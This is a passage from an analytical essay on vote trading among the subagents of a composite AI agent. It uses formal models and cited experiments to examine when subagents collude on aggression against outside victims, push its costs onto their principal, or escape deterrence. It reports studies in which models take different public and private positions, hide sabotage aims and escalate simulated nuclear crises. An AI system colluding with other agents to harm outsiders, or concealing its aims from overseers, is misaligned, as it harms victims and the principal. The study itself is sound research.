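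Side payments help C even if it has no veto. Suppose the campaigns are worth 7 and a majority decides. A and B have enough votes, but each gains only 3, and C would pay up to 4 to make one of them defect. They can prevent this by each paying C 1. C then loses only 2, no more than A or B still gains, so it can't outbid the deal. If the campaigns are worth 5, C can pay A and B slightly more than 1 each to drop them, and lose about 2 instead of 4. So if payments are easy and binding, the package passes at 7 and fails at 5 under both rules, though the veto affects how much C ends up with.

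So if the subagents have no money or substitute for it, unanimity can block deals that would benefit the group. In vote trading, trades that make sense for each voter can leave every voter worse off. Uslaner and Davis (1975) extended this paradox to unanimity in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*. They found that under unanimity, trades that would be good for the group don't benefit the members who would have to make them, and that the benefit goes to the member who doesn't trade.

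For example, one campaign might be worth 1 to A, −2 to B and 5 to C, and another −2 to A, 1 to B and 5 to C. B vetoes the first and A vetoes the second. If A and B gave up their vetoes in exchange for each other's, C would gain 10 and they would lose 1 each, so they don't. But C could easily compensate them for making the trade, which would again leave the victims with no protection.

Unanimity does protect members who stay out of a trade, because they can still veto any proposal they dislike. Charroin and Vanberg (2024), in *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*, examined the value of this protection by simulating committees of three and five members with up to 18 proposals and random gains and losses. When members vote for what they like, they gain on average twice as much under majority rule as under unanimity in a committee of three, and six times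 as much in a committee of five. When they trade support, they gain more under unanimity if there are enough proposals.

Charroin and Vanberg then had people vote in groups of three on three projects. The participants made many of the predicted deals, but they missed some of the more complicated ones and were less likely to make deals that lowered the group's total payoff. People's reluctance to harm one another may soften the effects of majority rule, but an AI subagent needn't share that reluctance.

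Language models have also behaved very differently under the two rules. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had GPT-4.1, by then an old model, play three representatives who were each told to get the best result for their own group. One of them made a final offer and all three voted on it. When their interests conflicted, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and each left one group worse off. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone. Each game ended in a vote on a single plan and the representatives couldn't pay each other, so the experiment tests what a veto blocks, but not how much someone would have to pay to buy it.

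### Divided jurisdictions

Sometimes each subagent controls one domain and has no vote on the others. It can then withhold access or permission, or grant it in exchange for access to another domain. For example, A's campaign might need passwords that B looks after, while B's campaign needs a budget that A controls. Each loses 2 by helping the other and gains 3 from the help it receives. Like the bystanders in Miller's case of the two officials, C can't vote to undo the swap, so it would have to offer A or B something to call it off.

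Aggression doesn't require trading if each subagent controls everything its own campaign needs. Launching a campaign brings its sponsor 3 whatever the others do, so all three launch and each ends up losing 1. The outcome is the same as after the worst round of logrolling, even though no subagent has supported another's campaign. A trade could reduce aggression here, because if all three agreed to hold back, each would get 0 instead of −1. Two of them wouldn't benefit from making this agreement alone, because each would give up a gain of 3 to avoid a loss of 2.

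### Weighted averaging

A composite agent might also act on an average of what its subagents want. If only one of three equally weighted subagents favours a campaign, the composite runs it at a third of full strength. No subagent can block a campaign completely, but each can always change the result a little by withholding its share of the weight, even when it isn't pivotal. The pooled distributions of Lee and colleagues are a multiplicative version of this rule.

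When A, B and C each back only their own campaign, all three campaigns run at a third of full strength and each subagent loses 1/3, so this rule produces some aggression even before anyone trades. A and B can then agree to back each other's campaigns, which raises both to two thirds. Each gains 1 from the increase in its own campaign and loses 2/3 from the increase in the other's. C can still offer to raise A's campaign from two thirds to full strength, whereas under majority rule it would have nothing left to offer A. A and C therefore trade, as do B and C, and all three campaigns end up at full strength, with each subagent losing 1 overall.

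Casella and Macé report a more favourable result for selling votes under such rules. If voters don't know one another's preferences, and those preferences all come from the same distribution, a market for votes leaves nobody worse off in expectation, because someone else's trade is as likely to help a bystander as to harm them. Laboratory experiments broadly matched this result, although some participants lost out in the long run. A, B and C don't meet the conditions for this result, because every campaign's retaliation falls on all of them and a trade between two always hurts the third.

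### Setting the agenda

An agenda setter decides which proposals come to a vote and what each one contains. It can keep a proposal off the agenda, and it can reward subagents by including things they want. This lets it produce the effects of logrolling, without any promises between subagents, by bundling several measures into one proposal that passes or fails as a whole.

*Slicing and Bundling* (Câmara and Eguia, 2017) illustrates the limits of bundling with a proposer who has no vote but wants to pass measures on education, gun control and taxes. Each measure is worth +3 to one of three voters and −2 to the other two, just like the campaigns of A, B and C, so the voters reject each measure alone and all three as a single bill. A bill with two of the measures passes, but the third then fails because there is no other measure left to bundle it with.

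The proposer gets all three measures passed by splitting each in half and pairing the halves into three bills. The first bill combines education and gun control, the second education and taxes, and the third gun control and taxes. Two voters gain from each bill, so all three pass, and every voter ends up 1 worse off, as A, B and C did after their separate deals. But those subagents had to find each other and bargain, whereas these voters only have to vote for the bills that benefit them.

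Câmara and Eguia prove that, unless the rule is unanimity, a proposer who makes the best use of this power leaves many voters no better off than if nothing had passed. Under simple majority, at least half of the voters are in this position. If enough voters to pass a bill were strictly better off, the proposer could have added more of what it wanted and used up their gains. The proof assumes that the proposer can't pass everything in a single bill but can pass something.

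The proposer may even add a measure that none of the voters wants. Casella and Macé make this point about a package that gives voters more than they need to support it. A and B each gain 1 from their pair of campaigns, so they would still pass the pair if it came with a further attack that reduced each one's gain by 0.9 and benefited only the proposer. No trade among the subagents would have led to that attack. An investigator who assumed that every hostile act had a sponsor among the voting members would overlook the proposer.

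Slicing can hurt voters even when they agree on which measures are best and worst. In another of Câmara and Eguia's examples, there are two voters, and either can pass a bill alone. Both like the education measure, dislike gun control, and dislike the tax measure most. The proposer writes one bill with half of the education measure and all of gun control, which wins the vote of the voter who minds gun control less. A second bill combines the other half of the education measure with a fifth of the tax measure, and wins the vote of the voter who minds taxes less. Both bills pass, and both voters end up worse off. They would like to agree to reject everything, but each would be tempted to break the agreement. When voters share a ranking in this way, they all do at least as well under unanimity as under any other voting rule. They also do at least as well when the proposer may submit only one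 bill as when it may submit several.

Limiting A, B and C to one bill would do much less, because they rank the campaigns differently. A single bill could contain all of A's and B's campaigns and half of C's. A and B would break even, which Câmara and Eguia count as enough for a yes vote, and C would lose 2.5. Requiring unanimity would stop the agenda setter entirely if each campaign is worth 5, because every campaign then costs the members together more than it brings them. Any bill would leave at least one member worse off, and that member would veto it. If each campaign is worth 7, the agenda setter can propose all three, and everyone votes yes.

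A veto holder also can't control what comes to a vote. In a game that Ali ran with a different model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the three groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if they failed to agree. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first, who controlled the agenda, instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second vetoed it. Another available plan would have given the first representative 57 and left everyone better off than no agreement. Across 60 such games, the representative at risk always asked for a plan that helped everyone, but only six games ended with one. When Ali showed the agenda setter how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 games ended with a plan that helped everyone.

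## What makes a promise of support hold

Subagents that want different things and hold deciding votes still have to rely on each other's word, because a committee usually votes on one proposal at a time. Suppose A and B make their original deal under majority rule, with each campaign worth 5 to its sponsor, and A's campaign comes up first. B votes for it as agreed. When B's campaign comes up, supporting it would leave A 2 worse off, and B has nothing left to offer. A votes no and finishes with 3 instead of 1. But B can predict this, so it votes against A's campaign, and neither campaign goes ahead.

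Only A is tempted to cheat here. B supports A first and gets help with its own campaign afterwards, like the grower of early apples in Miller's example, so it has nothing to gain by letting A down.

### How a future can hold the bargain together

Now suppose the same two votes come round again and again, always with A's campaign first. B supports A for as long as A has always repaid, and never again after that. How A responds depends on its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight it puts on the next round compared with the present one. Keeping the bargain brings A 1 in every round, which is worth

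1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

An agent that breaks its promise of support gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. The bargain therefore holds if the value of keeping the promise, 1/(1 − δ), is at least 3, which requires δ to be at least 2/3.

The same calculation works for other values. If a sponsor gains g from its own campaign and loses l from its partner's, the condition is

δ ≥ l/g

If a campaign is worth 7 instead of 5, g is 5 and a discount factor of 2/5 is enough. If the first campaign has already made an enemy and the second provokes 1.5 units of extra retaliation, A loses 2.5 instead of 2 by repaying B, and needs a discount factor of 5/6. So when victims join forces, the promise is harder to keep as well as less valuable.

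An AI subagent may not be impatient in the way a person is, but δ can also stand for the chance of another round. A then has reason to keep its word only if that chance is at least two in three each time, which means expecting at least three rounds in total. The campaigns themselves may lower the chance, because the system's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, could discover them and shut the system down. If the risk of that were one in two each round, A would have no reason to keep its word.

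A known end date is just as bad. In the last round, A has no future cooperation to lose and will cheat, so B refuses to help. A then has nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round. *CoopEval* (2026), which compares ways of sustaining cooperation between language-model agents, also treats the players' not knowing when the repetition ends as crucial.

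B's threat to stop trading also has to be believable. After A cheats, both would be better off resuming trade, so B may be tempted to forgive. If B refuses for only two rounds, A saves 2 now and loses at most 2 later, so the threat will not deter A if A discounts the future at all. Three rounds of refusal are enough if A's discount factor is about 0.81 or higher.

C could also ruin the arrangement by accepting a deal with A after A has cheated B. C would gain 1 per round from the deal, and A would have lost nothing. The threat works only if C knows how A treated B and expects the same treatment, and if A cannot come back under a new name.

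Carrubba and Volden (2000), in *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions*, built a model of this kind for legislatures. As Casella and Macé describe it, legislators in each period vote on a series of proposals one by one. If they are patient enough, they support one another's proposals, because they fear losing their own projects later more than they are tempted to vote down a colleague's. They also choose their voting rule in advance, when they have reason to favour including everyone, though they will later have reason to favour the smallest coalition that can win. Carrubba and Volden find that legislators almost never choose a rule that guarantees either outcome, and that the coalitions that form are just large enough to sustain cooperation.

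In the example with A, B and C, giving every member a veto makes promises harder to keep because it makes the deal larger. Suppose each campaign is worth 7. With vetoes, all three campaigns must be in the deal, so A, which goes first, then owes two votes instead of one. It gets 1 per round by keeping its promises and 5 once by breaking them, so it needs a discount factor of at least 4/5, double what the two-member deal required.

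Under majority rule, a third member can have the opposite effect. If A defaults on B, B's campaign still passes with C's vote, so A saves nothing by cheating alone. But C's campaign comes last, so A and B can drop it together once their own have passed.

The minimum of 2/3 is specific to this example. *Legislative cooperation among impatient legislators* (2006) shows that impatient legislators can sustain cooperation in all but rare cases when they bargain repeatedly over policies with enough separate dimensions.

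### People who repay without a future

Human voters sometimes keep such bargains even when the theory gives them no reason to. In *Reciprocity and Resistance to Comprehensive Reform*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) put students in committees of three that voted on three bills in turn. Each bill gave one member 6 points, took 2 from each of the others, and needed two votes to pass. The students could not talk or sign agreements. They played twelve rounds, but a computer reshuffled the committees each time, so nobody could build a reputation. Purely selfish members would have rejected every bill.

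When votes were public, 67 per cent of the members who stood to lose from the first bill voted for it anyway, compared with 40 per cent for the second bill. In secret ballots the figures were 35 and 22 per cent. Early bills got more support because the members they hurt still had bills of their own to come and hoped for votes in return.

Many of them got no support in return. Among members whose own bill had passed, only 30 per cent supported any later bill in open ballots, and 24 per cent did in secret ones. In a later paper, *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (2020), Fischbacher and Schudy found that in open ballots the first winners backed the second member's bill 39 to 48 per cent of the time if that member had supported theirs, and about 5 per cent if not. So the students' support depended on what they had received, as it must in a logroll.

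Whether such a repayment rate can sustain trading depends on the stakes. A student gave up 2 points for a chance to receive 6, which is worthwhile if the chance of repayment is above one in three. B gives up 2 for a chance to receive 3, so it needs a chance above two in three. The students' repayment rate would have been high enough to sustain trading in their own game but too low in B's.

This kind of trust can also prevent a better deal. In some sessions the committee first voted on a package of all three bills, which would have given everyone 2 points but needed unanimous support. Members whose bill would come first if the package failed vetoed it 47 per cent of the time when open ballots would follow, compared with 25 per cent when the ballots would be secret. In the open-ballot sessions, their veto rate rose from about 20 per cent in early rounds to about 70 per cent in late ones, as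 they learned that they could usually do better by trading. They had no contract guaranteeing a trade and vetoed the package in the hope that someone would seek their favour.

### Favours and memory among language models

Language models learn from human writing and may have picked up the same habit. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had pairs of agents debate whether to promote an employee, endorse a climate bill or submit a scientific manuscript. One agent in each pair had a reason to defer to the other. For example, a mid-level manager had doubts about a candidate for promotion whom a senior leader was sponsoring. On each turn, an agent gave an answer that its partner would never see, and then a public one. The prompts did not tell either agent to agree, persuade or win.

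In some of the study's 750 runs, which covered ten models, the researchers added a past favour or a future dependence. For example, the manager might learn that the senior leader had once secured the manager's promotion, or would soon help judge the next one. Without these additions, the targeted agent's public and confidential positions differed on 2.8 per cent of its turns. With a past favour or a future dependence that made agreement advantageous, they differed on 39.9 per cent. With additions that strengthened the agent's original view, they differed on 0.5 per cent, so extra background alone did not cause the split.

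The models varied enormously:

| Model | Past favour | Future dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Grok 4 | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 90.7% |

Averaged over all ten models, agent A chose to split on about 46 per cent of turns when B had done it a favour, and on about 34 per cent when it would depend on B later. If A repaid B only to keep B's support in later rounds, it would split more often in the second case. The result looks more like the students' reciprocity, although an agent might reasonably guess that it will need a past helper again.

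One of the scripts contains something close to a trade. The policy director of an environmental group learns that the group once publicly backed the coalition chair despite private doubts, and then received a large share of the coalition's funding. Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing the director, wrote confidentially that it had supported the chair only to protect the group's standing and access to future funding.

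Even this is not logrolling. The favour was a fixed part of the story, and the chair had no money to grant or withhold during the debate. The two agents also had no separate measures on which to trade support. The scripted reward was funding, which would make it a side payment. Ordinary deference to a superior could also produce the same behaviour. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues warn against reading the confidential answers as the models' real beliefs. The experiment does show that a favour or a dependence can change the position some models take in public, without anyone instructing them to repay it.

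Repeated trading also requires an agent to remember how others behaved and act on it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested this with five parties that negotiated twenty times in a row. Each negotiation concerned a new project with five issues, such as budget, location and compensation, and four of the five parties had to accept a deal. One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, the parties rated their trust in one another from 0 to 1, and they carried only these scores into the next.

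The agents were good at spotting the saboteur. In the main setting, with two hard bargainers among the honest parties, they gave it the lowest score in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments by the fifth game. But having the scores did not significantly raise the rate of agreement unless the researchers also explained how to use trust when making proposals and voting, and even then it rose only for some models. With one hard bargainer instead of two, agreement for Grok-4.1-Fast rose from 45.5 to 68.5 per cent of games. Gemini-2.5-Flash gained at most 16 points in that setting and showed no significant gain in the main one.

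Sarker and colleagues then separated the effect of the scores from that of the advice. When they gave advised Grok agents the scores formed by unadvised agents, agreement in the setting with one hard bargainer rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points over the unadvised agents' results. The same advice helped much less when every score was fixed at 0.5. The agents needed both a record of past behaviour and an explanation of how to use it.

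The experiment does contain one part of the repeated bargain. When an offer beat what the voter would get without a deal, agents accepted it more often from parties they trusted than from parties they distrusted. The difference averaged between 9 and 40 points, depending on the model and method. B's threat to withhold support from a cheating A requires this kind of behaviour.

In the experiment, no agent could owe another a vote. A score might show that a partner was reliable, but not that it had supported a particular project last week and expected something in return. None of the projects involved attacking anyone, and an honest party that accepted a good offer preferred that deal to no deal, whereas A must back a campaign that harms it. The agents could trade concessions on the issues within a project, but the experiment measured whether trust helped them reach agreement, not whether they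 repaid support across games.

### Arrangements that can replace repetition

Subagents that meet only once, or forget everything between meetings, would need something else to hold them to a deal. The possibilities make very different demands:

| Arrangement | Memory of past dealings | Recognisable partners | Visible conduct | Future dealings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition with one partner | Needed | Needed | To the partner | Needed |
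| Reputation among many | Needed, and shared | Needed | To future partners | Needed |
| Binding contract | Not needed | Needed | To whoever enforces it | Not needed |
| Punishment by a third party | Not needed by the traders | Needed | To the third party | Only until the penalty |
| Linked votes | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| One bundled vote | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
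| Copies that choose alike | Not needed | Each must know the other is a copy | Not needed | Not needed |

A binding contract must penalize A by at least 2 for voting against B's campaign, so A must have something to lose. *CoopEval* uses a different kind of contract, in which a player commits to share what it gains when another player helps it at a loss. If A shared enough of its gain to cover B's loss, that would be a side payment, and A would not owe B a vote.

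Voting on both campaigns at the same moment does not solve the problem, because each subagent saves 2 by voting no, whatever the other does. The votes have to be linked so that neither counts unless both subagents vote yes. A mediator of the sort *CoopEval* describes, which publishes in advance what it will do in every situation, could link them. It could commit to casting both votes in favour if both subagents hand them over, and to voting against otherwise. A simultaneous exchange of actual ballots, which Riker and Brams assumed in their theory of vote trading, also works.

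An agenda setter can get the same effect by putting both campaigns into one proposal. However, linking or bundling votes settles only what the group decides. If B's campaign later needs passwords or work from A, A can still let it fail by withholding them.

A third party can punish whoever breaks a promise of support. In American politics, a political party can partly fill this role. *Logrolling in the U.S. Congress* (Stratmann, 1995) examines votes on subsidies for farm, labour and urban interests. It suggests that many Democratic congressmen changed their votes because of logrolling agreements, and that the Democratic party helped its members make them. The enforcer needs its own reason to punish defaulters, such as wanting the coalition to last, and must be able to tell a broken promise from an honest change of mind.

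### Whether copies can rely on one another

Subagents that are copies of a single model might seem able to trust one another without any of these mechanisms. Suppose A and B must vote at the same time, and each knows that the other thinks exactly as it does. Both will then make the same choice, so each gets 1 if they support each other and 0 if they cheat. By this argument, A should cooperate.

Real copies would not match perfectly, because they see different prompts and their outputs are often partly random. Let q₁ be the chance that B supports A given that A supports B, and q₀ the chance that B does so given that A refuses. Supporting B brings A an average of 3q₁ − 2, and refusing brings 3q₀. Cooperation is better only if

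q₁ − q₀ > 2/3

This is again the ratio of l to g. If B is equally likely to match A's choice whichever option A picks, it has to match more than five times in six, so a slight similarity between A and B is not enough.

The argument also depends on how A reasons. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice causes, and A's vote does not cause B's. A therefore treats B's vote as fixed and is better off by 2 if it refuses, so two perfect copies that reason this way will both refuse. Under evidential decision theory, A can treat its own choice as evidence of B's, which the case for cooperation requires. Philosophers have not settled which theory is right, so the argument works only if two subagents share evidential reasoning as well as weights.

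Even copies of the same agent may fail to keep a promise of support when they vote in sequence. By the time A has to return B's support, it has already seen B vote yes, so A's own choice can't be evidence about that vote. A would have to stick to a policy it would have chosen before the voting began, even though breaking it would now benefit A more. B may be able to predict what A will do by imagining itself in A's place, but an accurate prediction doesn't give A a reason to keep the promise. If B foresees that it would cheat in A's place, it can expect A to cheat too and has reason to refuse its support from the start.

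Copies that trade support also need to make decisions in similar ways while wanting different things. Giving them separate instructions could produce that combination, but it also makes their situations less similar. A's campaign comes first and B's comes second, so a sensible choice for one is not necessarily sensible for the other.

The negotiations run by Sarker and colleagues are some evidence against relying on copies of one model to cooperate. All five parties normally used the same model, with different instructions and private scores. Every game had at least one deal that the four honest parties could all accept and could pass without the saboteur. Yet without trust scores, the Gemini and Grok agents reached agreement in only 36.5 to 47 per cent of games. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini managed about 95 per cent in the main setting, so the choice of model mattered far more than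 the fact that the agents shared one.

In about 90 per cent of the failed games among Gemini agents with trust scores in the main setting, a proposal that suited every honest party failed because one hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected it. The hard bargainers seldom noticed that their vote was decisive. The experiment did not test whether the agents would have cooperated more if they had known they were copies.

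Sharing a model did not make a party's aims easy to detect either. Grok agents identified a saboteur running on Gemini more often than one running on Grok, by 9.5 percentage points in the main setting and 5.4 in the other. Gemini agents also tended to find the Grok saboteur harder to spot, so Grok was probably better at hiding its aims, including from copies of itself.

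## Who pays for the aggression

Subagents that trade support and keep their promises can gain from a bad measure because others bear part of the harm. Those others may be subagents left out of the bargain, the composite agent as a whole and its principal, or the victim outside. An excluded subagent can look for a deal of its own and a principal can shut the system down, but a victim has to retaliate, sue or pay.

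### Subagents outside the bargain

Riker and Brams designed an example in which three voters decide six proposals by majority and each voter is left out of one trade. To apply the example to aggression, suppose the proposals are truces with six neighbours, so that rejecting one means war.

| Voter | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | Total if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | 2 |
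| 2 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | 2 |
| 3 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | 2 |

Each truce has two supporters and one opponent, so all six pass if nobody trades votes. But voter 3 badly wants to defeat X, which voter 2 supports only mildly, and their positions are reversed on Y. Voter 2 therefore agrees to vote against X in return for voter 3's vote against Y. Both truces fail, and each trader gives up a gain of 2 to avoid a loss of 4. Voter 1, who valued each of these two truces at 3, loses 6. Voters 1 and 2 then make the same kind of trade on W and Z, and voters 1 and 3 on T and V.

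| After this trade | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 defeat X and Y | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 defeat W and Z | −2 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 defeat T and V | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Riker and Brams conclude in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* that occasional trading is probably good for society and that trading becomes harmful when everybody does it. But if the voters' gains and losses can be added up, their own table shows a net loss from even the first trade, because voter 1 loses more than the other two gain together.

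At the end, all three could agree to hand back their ballots and return to 2 each. Casella and Macé point out that this would only restart the trading, which could then repeat in a cycle. They also describe a different second trade, after which the trading stops. After defeating X and Y, voters 2 and 3 trade again over W and V, and each gains 1 more. They finish with 5 each and voter 1 with −8. Voter 1 no longer holds a ballot that could change any result, and the other two would lose by going back. A bargain among all the members can therefore help when everyone has lost, but it doesn't help a member whom the others have singled out.

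### The composite agent and its principal

In the example with A, B and C, the subagents absorb all 6 units of retaliation for each campaign. In a real system, some of it would probably fall on others. If a team of agents sabotages a competitor, the company that runs them gets the fine and loses the customers, while the agents may not notice.

Let f be the fraction of the retaliation that falls on the principal. If all three campaigns go ahead, each subagent gains

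5 − 6(1 − f)

which is positive once f is above one sixth. Beyond that point even a rule of unanimity gives the principal no protection, because no subagent has a reason to use its veto. If f is one half, each subagent gains 2 from the three campaigns and the principal loses 9. Everyone on the inside is still worse off by 3 in total, as when the subagents bore all the retaliation, but now the whole loss lands on the one party without a vote.

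In Snyder's account, each taxpayer lost too little from any one programme to organise against it. A principal is a single party, so it doesn't have that problem, but it does have to notice what the subagents are doing and trace a loss back to the bargain that caused it.

### Charging the traders for the victim's loss

Each victim loses 10, and so far no subagent has counted this. Suppose that somebody charged every subagent a fraction s of the victims' losses. The two campaigns in A and B's package do 20 units of harm, so A's gain becomes

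1 − 20s

At s = 0.05, the gain is zero and the trade stops, even though the three subagents together would bear only 15 per cent of the victims' losses.

Such a small charge can stop the trade because each trader is also charged for its partner's campaign. If A could attack without anyone's consent, it would gain 3 − 10s from its own campaign, so it would attack until s reached 0.3. Trades with a bigger margin take a higher charge to stop. When each campaign is worth 7, the charge has to reach 0.15.

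Even a charge below 0.05 makes the bargain more fragile. At s = 0.02, A gets 2.8 from its own campaign and loses 2.2 by repaying B, so it still gains 0.6 from the package. But to keep its word in a repeated bargain, A would need a discount factor of about 0.79, up from 0.67.

However, full compensation would not stop every harmful trade. Each campaign would then cost the subagents 16 in total, 6 from retaliation and 10 in compensation to the victims. Because C would bear a third of that cost, A and B would gain from trading support for any campaigns worth more than about 10.7 to their sponsors, although a campaign does more good than harm overall only if it is worth more than 16.

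### Where the charge could come from

Retaliation is the obvious source. Raising it from 6 to 7.5 units per campaign has the same effect on A as setting s at 0.05. However, A must expect the retaliation and care about it when it votes. If retaliation of size R comes with probability q, and only after t rounds, the trade stops when

q × δᵗ × R ≥ 7.5

where δ is again the discount factor. If the victim has an even chance of finding out who attacked it, R has to be 15. If retaliation is certain but ten rounds away, and δ is 0.9, R has to be about 21.5. With both the delay and the doubt, it has to be about 43. A subagent that expects its principal to have replaced it by then would ignore even that, and a badly damaged victim may be unable to hit back at all.

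Subagents patient enough to keep a bargain from one vote to the next also take distant retaliation seriously. But if an agenda setter bundles the campaigns into one vote, subagents that care only about the present can trade support without being deterred by later retaliation.

Retaliation has not looked like a dependable deterrent to language models. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led opposing powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. When one side used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time, according to *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026). An attacker therefore had good reason to expect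 a hard response, yet Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86 per cent of its games.

One model, GPT-5.2, escalated much further when games had a deadline. On a scale that ended at 1,000, its median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in deadline games. In one deadline game, it was mostly restrained for 18 turns, then chose an expanded nuclear campaign just before time ran out. A random accident built into the simulation turned that campaign into all-out war. A player that fears retaliation only while there are turns left to suffer it would be expected to act this way, but so would a player about to lose for good. The deadline games also had different storylines from the others, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story.

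Legal liability would usually fall on the principal first. A fine of 10 per campaign leaves s at zero unless the principal passes it on, for instance by cutting the budgets of the subagents responsible or by counting the harm in the reward that trains them. Stopping the trade between A and B takes a total penalty of 1.5 units per campaign if all three subagents share it equally, but only 1 unit if A and B alone share it, because C opposed the campaigns anyway and penalizing it deters nobody.

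The last possibility is that subagents care about the victim. A subagent that gave the victim's losses a twentieth of the weight of its own would need no outside charge. *DiplomacyAgent* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to this using teams of agents, with each team representing a fictional country. The team had to take a position on another country's wrongdoing, such as an annexation or the destruction of coral reefs, when its own country profited from it. A diplomat agent questioned specialists on matters such as national interests and relations with the offender, and then decided.

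Teams built on GPT-4o sided with their country's interests in 92 per cent of cases, compared with about 5 per cent for teams built on Qwen-Plus. GPT-4o's agents focused steadily more on national interest as they talked, while Qwen-Plus's agents did so at first and then returned to ethical arguments. Adding a legal expert who reminded the team of treaties and international law made every model's decisions less self-interested, although GPT-4o still strongly favoured its own side.

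Concern for victims also depended on how powerful the offender was. The agents took the self-interested position 41 per cent of the time when the offender was among the most powerful countries and 12 per cent when it was among the weakest. All of these models are old, and a newer one might behave differently. But the spread between them suggests that a developer can't assume a particular value of s just because the subagents are language models.

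### When trading support does not lead to aggression

Trading support does not inherently favor hostile measures. In Buchanan and Tullock's example, farmers use it to get roads repaired. It produces aggression only if the system can attack, the gains go mainly to the sponsors, and peaceful deals are worth less to the traders than an attack.

A and B might also be able to back each other's new product lines. Each product is worth 5 to its sponsor and costs each of the three subagents 1. A would gain 4 from its own product and lose 1 on B's, for a net gain of 3, compared with 1 from the campaigns. If the system has the resources for only one pair of projects, A and B will choose the products. If it has the resources for both pairs, they will do both and gain 4 each. A profitable peaceful deal therefore replaces a hostile one only when the two compete for the same resources.

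The victims can also make peace more attractive. They stand to lose 20, whereas A and B stand to gain only 2 between them. Any payment between those two figures in return for peace would leave the traders and the victims better off than the attacks would. (If A and B threatened the victims to get the money, that would already be external aggression, though a less destructive kind.)

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made the general version of this argument about states. Two of them are dividing $100. Either can go to war at a cost of $20 to each, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

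p − c_A and p + c_B

The range exists because fighting uses up resources that the two sides could have divided. A positive expected gain from attacking is therefore not enough to explain a war without a reason why the two sides didn't settle.

For rational states that act as single units, Fearon accepts two main explanations for war. A state may have private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. If both sides are sure they would win, for example, each demands at least $80 of the $100 and no split can satisfy them. Or one side may be unable to commit to keeping the settlement. A third explanation is that some prizes can't be divided. Fearon considers this logically sound but less convincing, because states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain. Lotteries can also settle who gets such a prize, and Mafia dons have used them to share out construction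 contracts without a fight.

Both main explanations could apply to a composite agent. In Payne's crises, the models often misled each other. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but once a crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions went further than it had signalled. A group that decides by trading votes may also be unreliable in keeping its commitments. A victim that has paid A and B for peace has no guarantee that C won't later offer one of them a better deal.

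### Political bias

There is another possible explanation that Fearon deliberately leaves aside, although he thinks it very important in practice: leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while other people pay for it. Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, turn this into a model. The person whose decision settles the matter holds a fraction a of the country's wealth and would get a fraction a′ of the spoils. Political bias is the ratio

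B = a′/a

An unbiased leader has a B of 1. Let w be the country's own wealth, W its opponent's, and p its chance of winning. War costs each country a fraction C of its wealth, and the winner also takes a fraction S of the loser's. The leader wants war if

B × p × S × W > [C + (1 − p) × S] × w

The left side is the expected gain and the right side the expected loss, as the leader sees them. With equal wealth and even odds, this simplifies to

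B > 1 + 2C/S

In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, both countries have a wealth of 100, C is 0.1 and S is 0.4. A leader then wants war if their bias, B, is above 1.5. An unbiased opponent would lose 10 on average from the war, so it is willing to pay up to 10 to avoid it, which is exactly enough to satisfy a leader with a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 4 would demand 12.5, and war would follow. If both leaders have a bias of 3, both want to fight and no payment can prevent war. Two unbiased countries always reach a settlement as long as they can pay each other and the recipient can commit to peace.

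Trading support gives subagents a bias of the same kind. A's own campaign brings A all of the gains and a third of the retaliation, which is a bias of 3. In the package with B, A gets half of the gains and still pays a third of the costs, so its bias is 1.5. In a package of all three campaigns the bias is 1. With m sponsors among N members,

B = N/m

which turns the earlier condition for a profitable package into a rule about bias: B times the value of a campaign must be more than the retaliation for it. If the principal bears half of the retaliation, every bias doubles, so even unanimous subagents would have a bias of 2.

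A bias of this size can lead a group to attack opponents it will probably fail to beat. In this model, an unbiased country never wants war when the odds of victory are proportional to wealth. With a bias of 1.5 and the same costs and spoils as above, a country wants to fight every richer opponent, even though it is more likely to lose than to win. Snyder's overexpanded empires look rather similar, since they took on stronger combinations of enemies.

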